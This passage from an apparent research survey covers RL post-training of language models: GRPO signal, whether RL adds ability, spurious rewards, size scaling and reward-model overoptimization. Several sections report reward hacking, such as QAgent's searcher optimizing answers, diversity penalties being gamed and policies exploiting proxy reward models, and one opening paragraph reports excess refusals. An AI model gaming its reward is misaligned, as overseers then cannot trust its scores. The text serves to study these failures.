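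StrategyQA also makes the refusal figures less certain. With distractors, the fully trained model reportedly answered 34.5% of its questions correctly and wrongly declined 85.6%, which adds up to more than 100%. Excluding this dataset, the rate of wrongly declining with distractors is 17% before training, 32% after training without the relevance reward, and 20% after training with it. The relevance reward therefore still reduces the excess caution, leaving the rate only 3 percentage points higher than before training.

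The relevance score also has a weakness, because a ranking model measures whether text is relevant to a question, not whether it is true. A confident elaboration of the question could therefore score well even if it is false. Rajapakse and de Rijke left the quality of the reasoning for future work.

### Using another model's answers as the reward

A small model can also search on behalf of another model that writes the answer. In *QAgent*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B to split a question into search queries, read the results and decide whether to search again. In the first of two GRPO stages, the model answered the question itself and earned a reward of 1 if the layout was valid and the answer matched the reference exactly.

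Later in such training, the model improved mainly at using the documents and less at finding them. Jiang and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, because a model that only searches for other models gains nothing from answering better. In the second stage, they therefore gave the retrieved documents to a generator, a frozen copy of Qwen, and rewarded the searching model when the generator's answer contained the reference answer. They added half a point if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the record of the search.

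The table shows the share of final answers that contain the reference, averaged over five question sets. Two generators, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, received the same documents.

| Source of documents | 3B generator | 7B generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.95% | 20.79% |
| One ordinary search | 23.88% | 26.65% |
| Search-R1 | 24.64% | 28.15% |
| QAgent before training | 24.82% | 26.95% |
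| QAgent after stage 1 | 26.63% | 29.82% |
| QAgent after both stages | 29.23% | 31.94% |

Search-R1, an earlier system, trains one model to both search and answer. Its average with the 3B generator is uncertain because the published results show identical scores for two of the five question sets. QAgent's two training stages made the documents it found more useful, raising scores by 4.4 points with the smaller generator and 5.0 with the larger one. When the searching model also wrote the answers, QAgent led Search-R1 by only half a point.

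Jiang and colleagues also compared generators of 3 and 7 billion parameters as the source of the reward. Training was more stable with the 7B generator, but the 3B generator gave better results overall. They suggest that the smaller model's instability helped prevent overfitting, and that if a small generator can answer correctly, the documents must have been sufficient. The second explanation fits the first row of the table, because the 7B generator answers more questions from memory and so more often rewards a search that contributed nothing. The comparison covers only two sizes, and the scores appear only in a graph, so it doesn't support a general rule about weaker generators.

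Jiang and colleagues tried to reward variety in the retrieved passages through penalties for repetition and limits on overlap, but all of these attempts led to severe reward hacking. They warn that a model can satisfy such a reward by retrieving more irrelevant passages.

### Why the starting success rate matters

GRPO learns about correctness from a prompt only if the group is mixed, with some answers right and some wrong. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of n independent answers is mixed with probability

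1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With eight answers and p = 0.05, the chance that all are wrong is 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the chance that all are right is negligible. The group is therefore mixed about 34% of the time.

| Chance that one answer is right | Mixed group of 8 | Mixed group of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 20% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 34% | 81% |

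The calculation applies to each question separately. A model with an average accuracy of 50% might get half the questions right every time and the rest wrong every time. No group would then contain both right and wrong answers.

This makes the method harder to use with a weak model. At a success rate of 1%, developers have to generate about 13 groups of eight answers to get a useful one. Errors in the checker also do more harm when the model is weak. If a model succeeds 5% of the time and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, almost half of the answers it rewards are wrong.

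Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe an "optimization dead zone" in which the questions a model could learn most from provide no signal. Developers can respond by choosing easier questions, beginning with SFT or sampling more answers per question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compares training sets of different difficulty with the same number of sampled answers. Questions of medium difficulty gave all three models their best average on five mathematics tests.

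A different reward can also help with groups in which every answer is wrong. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average. Training then makes the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers, though the reward doesn't indicate which of those are right.

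### Whether training adds ability

A model that learns only from its own successes might never learn to solve a problem it could not already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

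Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves A and solves B 92% of the time. Its average pass@256 is therefore 96%, while the trained model's is 50%. Training has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

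Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models were ahead for small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Results were similar for programming and mathematics with images. PPO, GRPO and four other algorithms differed little.

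A model that makes many attempts at a problem can reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it had answered correctly, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. Luck therefore doesn't explain the result on GSM8K.

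Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model, because the base model assigns it a high probability. There is less evidence for this claim, since the published comparison covers two competition problems, with 16 answers per problem from each model. Even if the probability is high, training could still make a useful change, because a base model may assign a fairly high probability to every step of a solution and still rarely produce the whole solution.

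ProRL, a reply published the same year, applied much longer reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, describes the recipe as more training steps, periodic resets of the reference model and a broad mixture of tasks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProRL extended what the model could solve in less familiar areas where the starting model did badly. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which featured heavily in the Qwen models' pretraining, so both results can be true.

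### Random and wrong rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out ability a model already has, even a poor reward might bring it out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 for the correct answer | 29.1 |
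| 1 for the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| 1 for a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| 1 at random, half the time | 21.4 |
| 1 for putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

These gains did not carry over to other model families. Random and wrong rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Smaller models were also less likely to benefit. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved with random rewards, but more slowly than the larger version.

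Shao and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the model's tendency to write solutions as Python code, which it cannot run. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training raised the share of answers with code to 90% or more. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, even a rise to 100% would have added only about 11.5 points, roughly half the gain from random rewards, so something else must have contributed.

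Shao and colleagues explain in a 2026 revision that random rewards can change a model because of clipping. Random rewards raise each token's probability as often as they lower it, so the changes should cancel out, but clipping makes them unequal. With the usual limits, a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 but fall only to 0.72. On balance, training therefore strengthens what the model already tends to do, which helps only if that behavior is good.

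Some of the test problems may also have been in Qwen's pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeats the experiment and again finds large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only accurate rewards led to steady improvement beyond the base model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the Qwen model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On the 2024 AIME competition, random and wrong rewards each added about 10 points. On the 2025 competition, written after the models' training data ended, every reward except the one for correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

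The starting scores are another reason for doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several papers, including this one, for measuring the untrained models badly, and argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen-Math is highly sensitive to the format of the prompt. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to present its answers as the test requires.

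The experiments weaken any conclusion drawn from Qwen alone, though they don't show that correct rewards are unnecessary. Gupta and Joshi, for example, cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500 after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% were reversed. Qwen's apparent tolerance for errors may be partly the same effect as its response to random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that a model's stage of training matters too. Early pretraining checkpoints barely improved with any reward, while later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. At the mid-training stage, after pretraining, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

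### Evidence from 2026

Newer experiments track individual problems instead of the average pass@k. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over 7,500 mathematics problems and tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Early in training, the model became able to solve a fair number of these, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the average fell. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

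The researchers attribute the losses to training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight answers to a problem is right, the model's success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly solve it. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers more alike. When they trained only on problems with no right answer among the eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests.

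Their final method, BBG, puts most of the weight on such problems. The table shows pass@1 followed by pass@256.

| Test | Base model | GRPO | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5%; 96.2% | 77.5%; 93.0% | 75.6%; 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4%; 53.3% | 10.8%; 46.7% | 9.9%; 63.3% |

BBG keeps most of the gain in pass@1 without the loss in pass@256. Its results are weaker evidence of new ability. It solved 19 of 30 AIME problems, while the base model solved 16, and its pass@256 on two other tests was almost the same as the base model's.

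Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 in a row 77% of the time. If training raises that rate to one in ten, the problem looks newly solvable even though the base model could already solve it occasionally. Pass@k can't distinguish a new ability from a very rare one that became common, though the difference hardly matters to a user who asks once.

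Nguyen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They divided the MATH training problems by difficulty and measured pass@128 after 512 steps of GRPO.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

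Training on hard problems preserved the range of solvable problems but barely extended it. When Nguyen and colleagues continued training to 2,048 steps, the model solved more and more of the problems the starting model could not solve, but it forgot how to solve easier ones. The overall score fell because the tests contain many problems the starting model could already solve. A model has less to forget on an unfamiliar kind of task, which would explain why ProRL's gains appeared on such tasks.

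Ordinary training runs still tend to support Yue and colleagues. In *What Broke & Why*, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the 10 problems that the base model had failed, so the team cancelled a longer run. The test was small, and they had not tried the ProRL recipe.

Outside help can more clearly extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues gave models of 7 and 8 billion parameters a few worked solutions from a teacher, for problems at or just beyond their limit, then trained them with GRPO. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary GRPO left it 0.5 points below. The solutions supplied information that the reward alone could not, so this is not evidence that reinforcement learning discovers new methods unaided.

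Studies of the models' internal workings disagree too. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes the final output probabilities but not how the model internally represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but had one by the end. The two studies measured different things, and a new internal feature does not necessarily enable the model to solve a new problem.

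*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning is most likely to produce new ability when pretraining has included some difficult problems but the model has not mastered them. In a controlled experiment that varied the number of difficult problems in the pretraining data, reinforcement learning under these conditions raised pass@128 on still harder problems by more than 22 points. It added little when pretraining had already covered the material well.

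Any loss of range matters more for some uses than for others. A person who asks a chat model one question benefits from a higher pass@1. A system that samples many answers and selects among them with a reliable checker, as in best-of-n, can lose more when rare correct answers disappear than it gains when common ones become more frequent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting which problems the base model solved but the trained model no longer solves, alongside the final score.

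## How the gains depend on the size of the trained model

Most of the experiments so far covered only one or two model sizes. Two studies that varied size much more widely seem to disagree about whether larger models benefit more. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that larger policies gained less from RLHF. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models learned more from the same data and the same amount of computation.

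### Smaller gains for larger policies

Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, used GLM models with 9, about 32 and about 200 billion parameters. They trained reward models on preference pairs for chat answers and on right-or-wrong labels for mathematics and programming. During PPO, the reward model scored each answer without a reference solution, so its score for a mathematics answer was a prediction of whether the answer was right.

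With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from RLHF fell from 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 points for the largest one. The average covers MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). Larger policies also gained less when the reward model had 200 billion parameters.

For the 9-billion-parameter policy, they also compared two reward models trained on the same data. The table shows scores in percent after PPO with 4 or 16 sampled answers per prompt.

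| Training | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 |
| 9B reward model, 4 answers | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 |
| 32B reward model, 4 answers | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 |
| 9B reward model, 16 answers | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 |
| 32B reward model, 16 answers | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 |

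With four answers per prompt, the larger reward model raised the average of the first three tests by 4.5 points and the smaller one by 2.8. With 16 answers, the gains were 4.8 and 3.9. The larger reward model did not help on MMLU, and the smaller one gave better results on AlignBench, a test of chat quality in Chinese. GRPO and PPO produced similar scores.

More training did not help much either. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts and tested the policy as training went on. Its scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench rose quickly at first and then almost stopped rising, while the reward model's scores for its answers kept going up. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model prevent RLHF from benefiting from more computation.

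### Faster learning in larger models

Tan and colleagues used GRPO with an exact-match reward to train the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, arranged from easy to hard, and tested the models on 500 problems held out from the same collection. They ran each configuration three times.

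Their measure is the test loss L, the share of test problems that the model gets wrong. They found that it falls roughly in a straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

log L = −k(N) · log X + E(N).

Here N is the number of parameters, X is either the amount of training data or the amount of computation, and E(N) sets the height of the line for a model of that size. The slope k(N) is the learning efficiency. Ten times as much data multiplies the share of wrong answers by 10^(−k), so a model with k = 0.1 would make about 21% fewer errors.

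The slope increases with size, but more and more slowly:

k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N).

K is the limit that the slope approaches in very large models, and N₀ is the size at which it reaches half of that limit. For the pretrained Qwen models and training data, the fit gives K = 0.163 and N₀ = 17 billion. The table applies these values to each size. The last column uses the slope and the model's final score to estimate how many points the last tenfold increase in data added.

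| Parameters | k | Errors removed by ten times the data | Final score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% | 7.0% | 1 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.013 | 3% | 11.6% | 3 |
| 3 billion | 0.024 | 5% | 18.2% | 5 |
| 7 billion | 0.048 | 10% | 33.8% | 8 |
| 14 billion | 0.074 | 16% | 45.0% | 10 |
| 32 billion | 0.106 | 22% | 54.0% | 13 |
| 72 billion | 0.132 | 26% | 60.7% | 14 |

These estimates are approximate. The paper also lists final scores up to about 5 points lower, though they show the same pattern. The straight line describes only the steep part of training, because the full curves flatten at both ends.

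All mid-sized models are below N₀, the range where size matters most. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters raises k by 55%, while going from 32 to 72 billion raises it by only 24%. This flattening, which Tan and colleagues call saturation, applies to the rate of learning. The 72-billion-parameter model still ends with the best score, but each of its training steps takes more than twice as much computation as a step of the 32-billion-parameter model, so for the same computation the smaller model is ahead at first.

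The evidence for saturation depends on very few models. *Learning from Less* (2026) describes the study by Tan and colleagues as covering 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, presumably based on its first version. If so, the sizes at which the curve flattens were added in the 2026 revision. Tan and colleagues could not test the limit itself because they had no Qwen2.5 model above 72 billion parameters, but a formula they fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted the largest model's slope well.

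They repeated the experiment with four instruction-tuned Llama 3 models of 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and both formulas again fitted closely. However, four sizes with a wide gap between 8 and 70 billion are a weak test of the curve's shape. According to the fitted values, the two families gain similar amounts at around 8 billion parameters, where ten times the data removes about 8% of errors for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7% for the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen. For the largest models, it removes 16% for Llama and 22% for Qwen.

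Small teams may find the result on repeated data more useful. Tan and colleagues kept the total number of training examples fixed and varied how often each problem appeared. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, while using it 100 times led to overfitting. A team with 2,000 good problems could therefore use each one 25 times and get nearly the same accuracy as from one pass over 50,000. But they measured only accuracy on single answers, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that repeated passes can narrow the range of problems a model solves in many attempts.

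The models' gains in mathematics did not carry over to other subjects. Scores improved on other mathematics tests, from GSM8K to competition problems, but hardly changed on programming and science questions. On logic puzzles, the larger models got worse, especially those with 14 billion parameters.

### Points, errors removed and learning efficiency

The two studies used different measures, and a large model can look worse by one and better by another. Suppose two models train on ten times as much data as before:

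| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Score before and after | 40%; 46% | 80%; 85% |
| Gain in points | 6 | 5 |
| Errors before and after | 60%; 54% | 20%; 15% |
| Share of errors removed | 10% | 25% |
| Learning efficiency k | 0.046 | 0.125 |

The larger model gains fewer points but removes 25% of its errors, two and a half times the smaller model's share. Its learning efficiency, k, is also higher, because both models used the same increase in data. If the larger model had needed a hundred times the data for the same improvement, it would still have removed 25% of its errors, but k would be only 0.062.

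A gain in percentage points shows how many more questions per hundred a user gets answered correctly. The share of errors removed allows a fairer comparison between models that start at different levels, but it can exaggerate changes when accuracy is already high. Going from 98% to 99%, for example, removes half the errors. Developers can use learning efficiency to estimate how much a model would improve with more data or computation.

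The choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. In Tan and colleagues' data, the larger models gained more both in points and in the share of errors removed. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the 9-billion-parameter policy started at an average of 32.3% on the three reasoning tests, so its gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. The 200-billion-parameter policy gained 1.9 points and would have had to start at about 71% to remove the same share. The paper doesn't give its starting score, but 71% is implausibly high for 2024. According to *Tülu 3*, GPT-4o scored 69% in November of that year on MATH alone, which was the easiest of the three tests for the small policy. The largest policy therefore very likely gained less by both measures.

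### Room left to improve

Larger models may gain less because they start with higher scores and have less room to improve. *ReToolSQL* (2026) offers this explanation for its own results, in which two Gemma 4 models were trained to write database queries with the same rewards and tools. The smaller model, E4B, improved from 65.1% to 68.5%, and the 31-billion-parameter model improved from 71.7% to 73.7%. But the smaller model also removed a larger share of its errors, 9.5% compared with 6.9%, so a higher starting point does not fully explain the difference unless many of the remaining errors were impossible to fix.

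A better test compares models of different sizes that start with similar scores. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) happens to include such a pair. Before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters averaged 37.9% and 37.7% on six benchmarks. Afterwards they averaged 51.0% and 54.6%. The larger model had about the same room to improve and gained almost 4 points more, which agrees with Tan and colleagues. This is only one pair of models, and they may have differed in ability despite their similar starting scores, since a pretrained model may lose points for how it presents its answers.

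A starting score can be misleading, as an experiment in *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) shows. The experiment trained three Qwen3 models to solve mathematics problems in Swahili, with one run per setting. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Parameters | Before | GRPO only | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 40.8 | 51.2 | 57.6 |
| 14 billion | 52.8 | 53.6 | 65.6 |
| 32 billion | 32.0 | 68.8 | 70.8 |

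From the smallest model to the largest, GRPO alone added 10.4, 0.8 and 36.8 points, so the gains don't change steadily with size. The scores after both SFT and GRPO do rise steadily with size. The largest model started with the lowest score, probably because it didn't answer in the required format. The paper suggests that it picked up the format during GRPO, while the smaller models needed SFT first.

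Training history can matter more than size. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a pretrained mathematics model gained about 10 to 15 points even when the scoring ignored formatting, while models already instruction-tuned for mathematics gained little.

Comparing sizes within a model family such as Qwen can't isolate the effect of size, because outsiders don't control what each model learned in pretraining. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, therefore pretrained their own models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO at several points during pretraining. The 4-billion-parameter model scored higher on MATH both before and after GRPO, but it did not gain more. Pretraining the smaller model on an additional 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text increased its gain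 substantially.

This conflicts with the steep rise in learning efficiency that Tan and colleagues found between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Bansal and colleagues trained each model until it stopped improving and compared the total gain, whereas Tan and colleagues measured how fast the loss fell. The Qwen models were also pretrained on far more text, and a larger model may need more text before its extra capacity makes a difference. For someone choosing a mid-sized model, its pretraining data may therefore matter more than a few billion extra parameters.

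### Learned and exact rewards

The two main studies also differ in the source of the reward. A check against the reference answer is equally accurate for small and large models, but a learned reward model is less accurate for a stronger policy, which makes fewer obvious mistakes and leaves ones that are harder to detect. A fixed reward model should therefore give a less useful signal as the policy improves.

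Several of Hou and colleagues' results fit this account. Reward rose without better test scores, and the small policy gained more from the larger reward model. The shrinking of gains as the policy grew under the 200-billion-parameter reward model also fits, because that model was over twenty times the size of the smallest policy but only the same size as the largest. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a similar benefit from larger reward models for a 7-billion-parameter policy, including a gain of about 3 points on the 2025 AIME competition when the reward model had 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

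Yet a policy can gain a great deal from a reward model much smaller than itself. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a Pythia policy with 6.9 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts using a reward model with 1 billion parameters. A variant of GRPO raised its win rate from 46.4% after SFT to 87.3%. A 1-billion-parameter policy trained with the same method reached only 28.6%. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size alone, because the two experiments used different models to label preferences, and the model that labelled the larger policy's data also judged its summaries. But it does show that a larger policy need not gain less from a learned reward.

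Reinforcement learning can also substantially improve large models after SFT. *T1* (2025) reports that it raised the scores of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by more than 10 points on MATH-500 and more than 20 on AIME. Large policies therefore don't always gain as little as they did in the study by Hou and colleagues.

The type of reward is the most plausible explanation for the conflict, but nobody has isolated its effect. The two studies also used different model families, problems and amounts of training, and their model sizes barely overlap. Tan and colleagues' formula predicts that gains level off above 32 billion parameters, not that they fall by more than half. Researchers would have to train the same policies on the same problems twice, once with a learned reward and once with exact checking, to separate the effect of the reward from these other differences.

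### Question answering and chat

Long reasoning helps in mathematics, and small models do it badly, so mathematics may favour large models more than other tasks do. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) instead used short factual questions, which the models had to answer from memory without writing out any reasoning. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model compared each answer with the reference and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The test excluded any fact that appeared in the training questions, so a model could not improve by learning the answers during training.

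The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real questions from Google users, before and after GRPO.

| Qwen2.5 | Before | After | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 21.4% | 34.1% | 12.7 | 16% |
| 14 billion | 25.2% | 41.9% | 16.6 | 22% |
| 32 billion | 27.9% | 42.1% | 14.1 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 34.6% | 49.6% | 15.0 | 23% |

The smallest model gained least by both measures, but the gains show no trend with size from 14 billion parameters upwards. Size matters much less here than in mathematics. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as a model ten times its size that had not been trained this way.

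The same 72-billion-parameter model supplied the reward and graded the test, which could have hidden reward hacking. Yang and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand and found that the model's grades matched human judgments 89% of the time before training and 95% after. The grader never accepted an answer that people rejected.

The gains came from facts the models already held but seldom produced. One or two attempts after training were often as good as 16 or 32 before it, and with 256 attempts each, the difference nearly disappeared. When the original model's default reply was wrong but 9 to 16 of its 128 samples were right, training corrected the default reply about half the time. When none of the 128 samples was right, training corrected it 6% to 13% of the time.

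This suggests a limit for small models, which start with less factual knowledge. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters correctly answered only about 4% to 5% of the obscure questions in SimpleQA, and training did not meaningfully improve this. The gains also depended on the reward accepting correct answers that were worded differently. When strict exact match replaced the judge, the gains on Natural Questions for three models of this size fell from 13–16 points to 1–4.

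For chat, the few comparisons available favour larger models, as with DPO in Apertus 1.5. *Tülu 3* applied one recipe at three sizes, and the final models won 34.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 at 8 billion parameters, 49.8% at 70 billion and 51.4% at 405 billion. These scores also reflect how good each model was before the preference stage. At 405 billion, DPO raised the win rate from 30.4% to 49.8%, and verifiable rewards added another 1.6 points.

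*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on creative writing and found that larger ones reached higher ratings under a fixed judge, though with one type of judge the largest also declined earliest. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compared models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on tasks with software tools, using four reward designs. The 7-billion-parameter models learned faster and more steadily under all four designs and finished with higher success rates. The smallest models struggled to get started when rewarded only for completing the whole task.

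### Sizes without good evidence

Only training with exact rewards in mathematics has been studied across a dense range of model sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results for the smallest models are still hard to interpret, because their measured learning efficiency depends heavily on the difficulty of the test. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen ended at 7% because its test problems were so difficult for it, whereas the 1-billion-parameter model of Bansal and colleagues, which had very little pretraining, rose from about 2% to 18% on easier grade-school problems. Below 500 million parameters, the main evidence comes from the PPO experiments of Haque and colleagues, who measured fluency and not correct answers.

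The sweep by Hou and colleagues starts at 9 billion parameters, so it leaves out most mid-sized models. Its gains shrink as models grow, but it would be a guess to conclude that a 1-billion-parameter model gains more than 4.4 points. The factual recall results start at 7 billion parameters, and no comparable series covers 1 to 7 billion.

The largest gap in the evidence is about how people judge the models' answers, which is what RLHF was designed to improve. No recent study has trained a closely spaced series of models between 1 and 14 billion parameters on the same human preferences and had people compare the answers. Recent work on chat either compares two or three widely spaced sizes or uses a model as the judge. For reading comprehension, the latest comparisons across sizes are from 2022.

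## Overoptimization and the size of the reward model

A fixed reward model can keep giving a policy higher scores after the policy's answers have stopped improving, as Hou and colleagues saw in their longest training run. If training continues, the answers often get worse. This overoptimization limits how much a mid-sized model can gain from a learned reward. How soon it begins depends on the reward model's size, training data and scoring method.

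### Why high scores attract errors

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error. The highest scores then go to answers that are good and also to answers with lucky errors. If quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions, the share of a rise in score that reflects real quality is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

When the variance of the reward model's random errors equals the variance of quality, half of the rise in score is real improvement. Errors of this kind make the score exaggerate the improvement, but quality still rises with the score.

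Quality falls only if the reward model makes systematic errors on text unlike its training data. For instance, if longer answers were better in its training examples, it may keep rewarding length when extra words no longer help. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that high scores go with real quality early in training, but strong optimization then moves the policy towards unfamiliar answers, where the score depends mostly on superficial features. This does not require the policy to have any information about the reward model. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable whether or not the scores are accurate, so the next batch contains more overrated answers.

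*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from best-of-n sampling with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of only 12 million parameters. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23. Of 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90. A much larger reward model, used as the reference, gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. The reference model also made mistakes, giving its highest score, 0.55, to an answer about potholes.

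### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing overoptimization directly would require people to rate answers from many stages of many training runs. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, with best-of-n or PPO, and recorded how the gold score changed.

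With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α governs the early improvement and β the later decline. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The researchers found the formulas by trying several shapes. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

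The gold score peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β · exp(α/β − 1).

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats of KL divergence, which takes about 150 samples per question. The peak gain is 1 standard deviation of the gold score, and the gain falls back to zero at d = 4. Sixteen samples already give a gain of 0.90, so using best-of-n on a modest scale gets most of the benefit and stays well short of the decline. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak gain rises to 1.25, but reaching it takes about 1,400 samples.

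For reinforcement learning with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.48 when d = e², or about 7.4, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 55 nats. In the experiments, PPO also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimize, but reached a higher peak gold score. A KL limit that suits one method can therefore be badly wrong for the other.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

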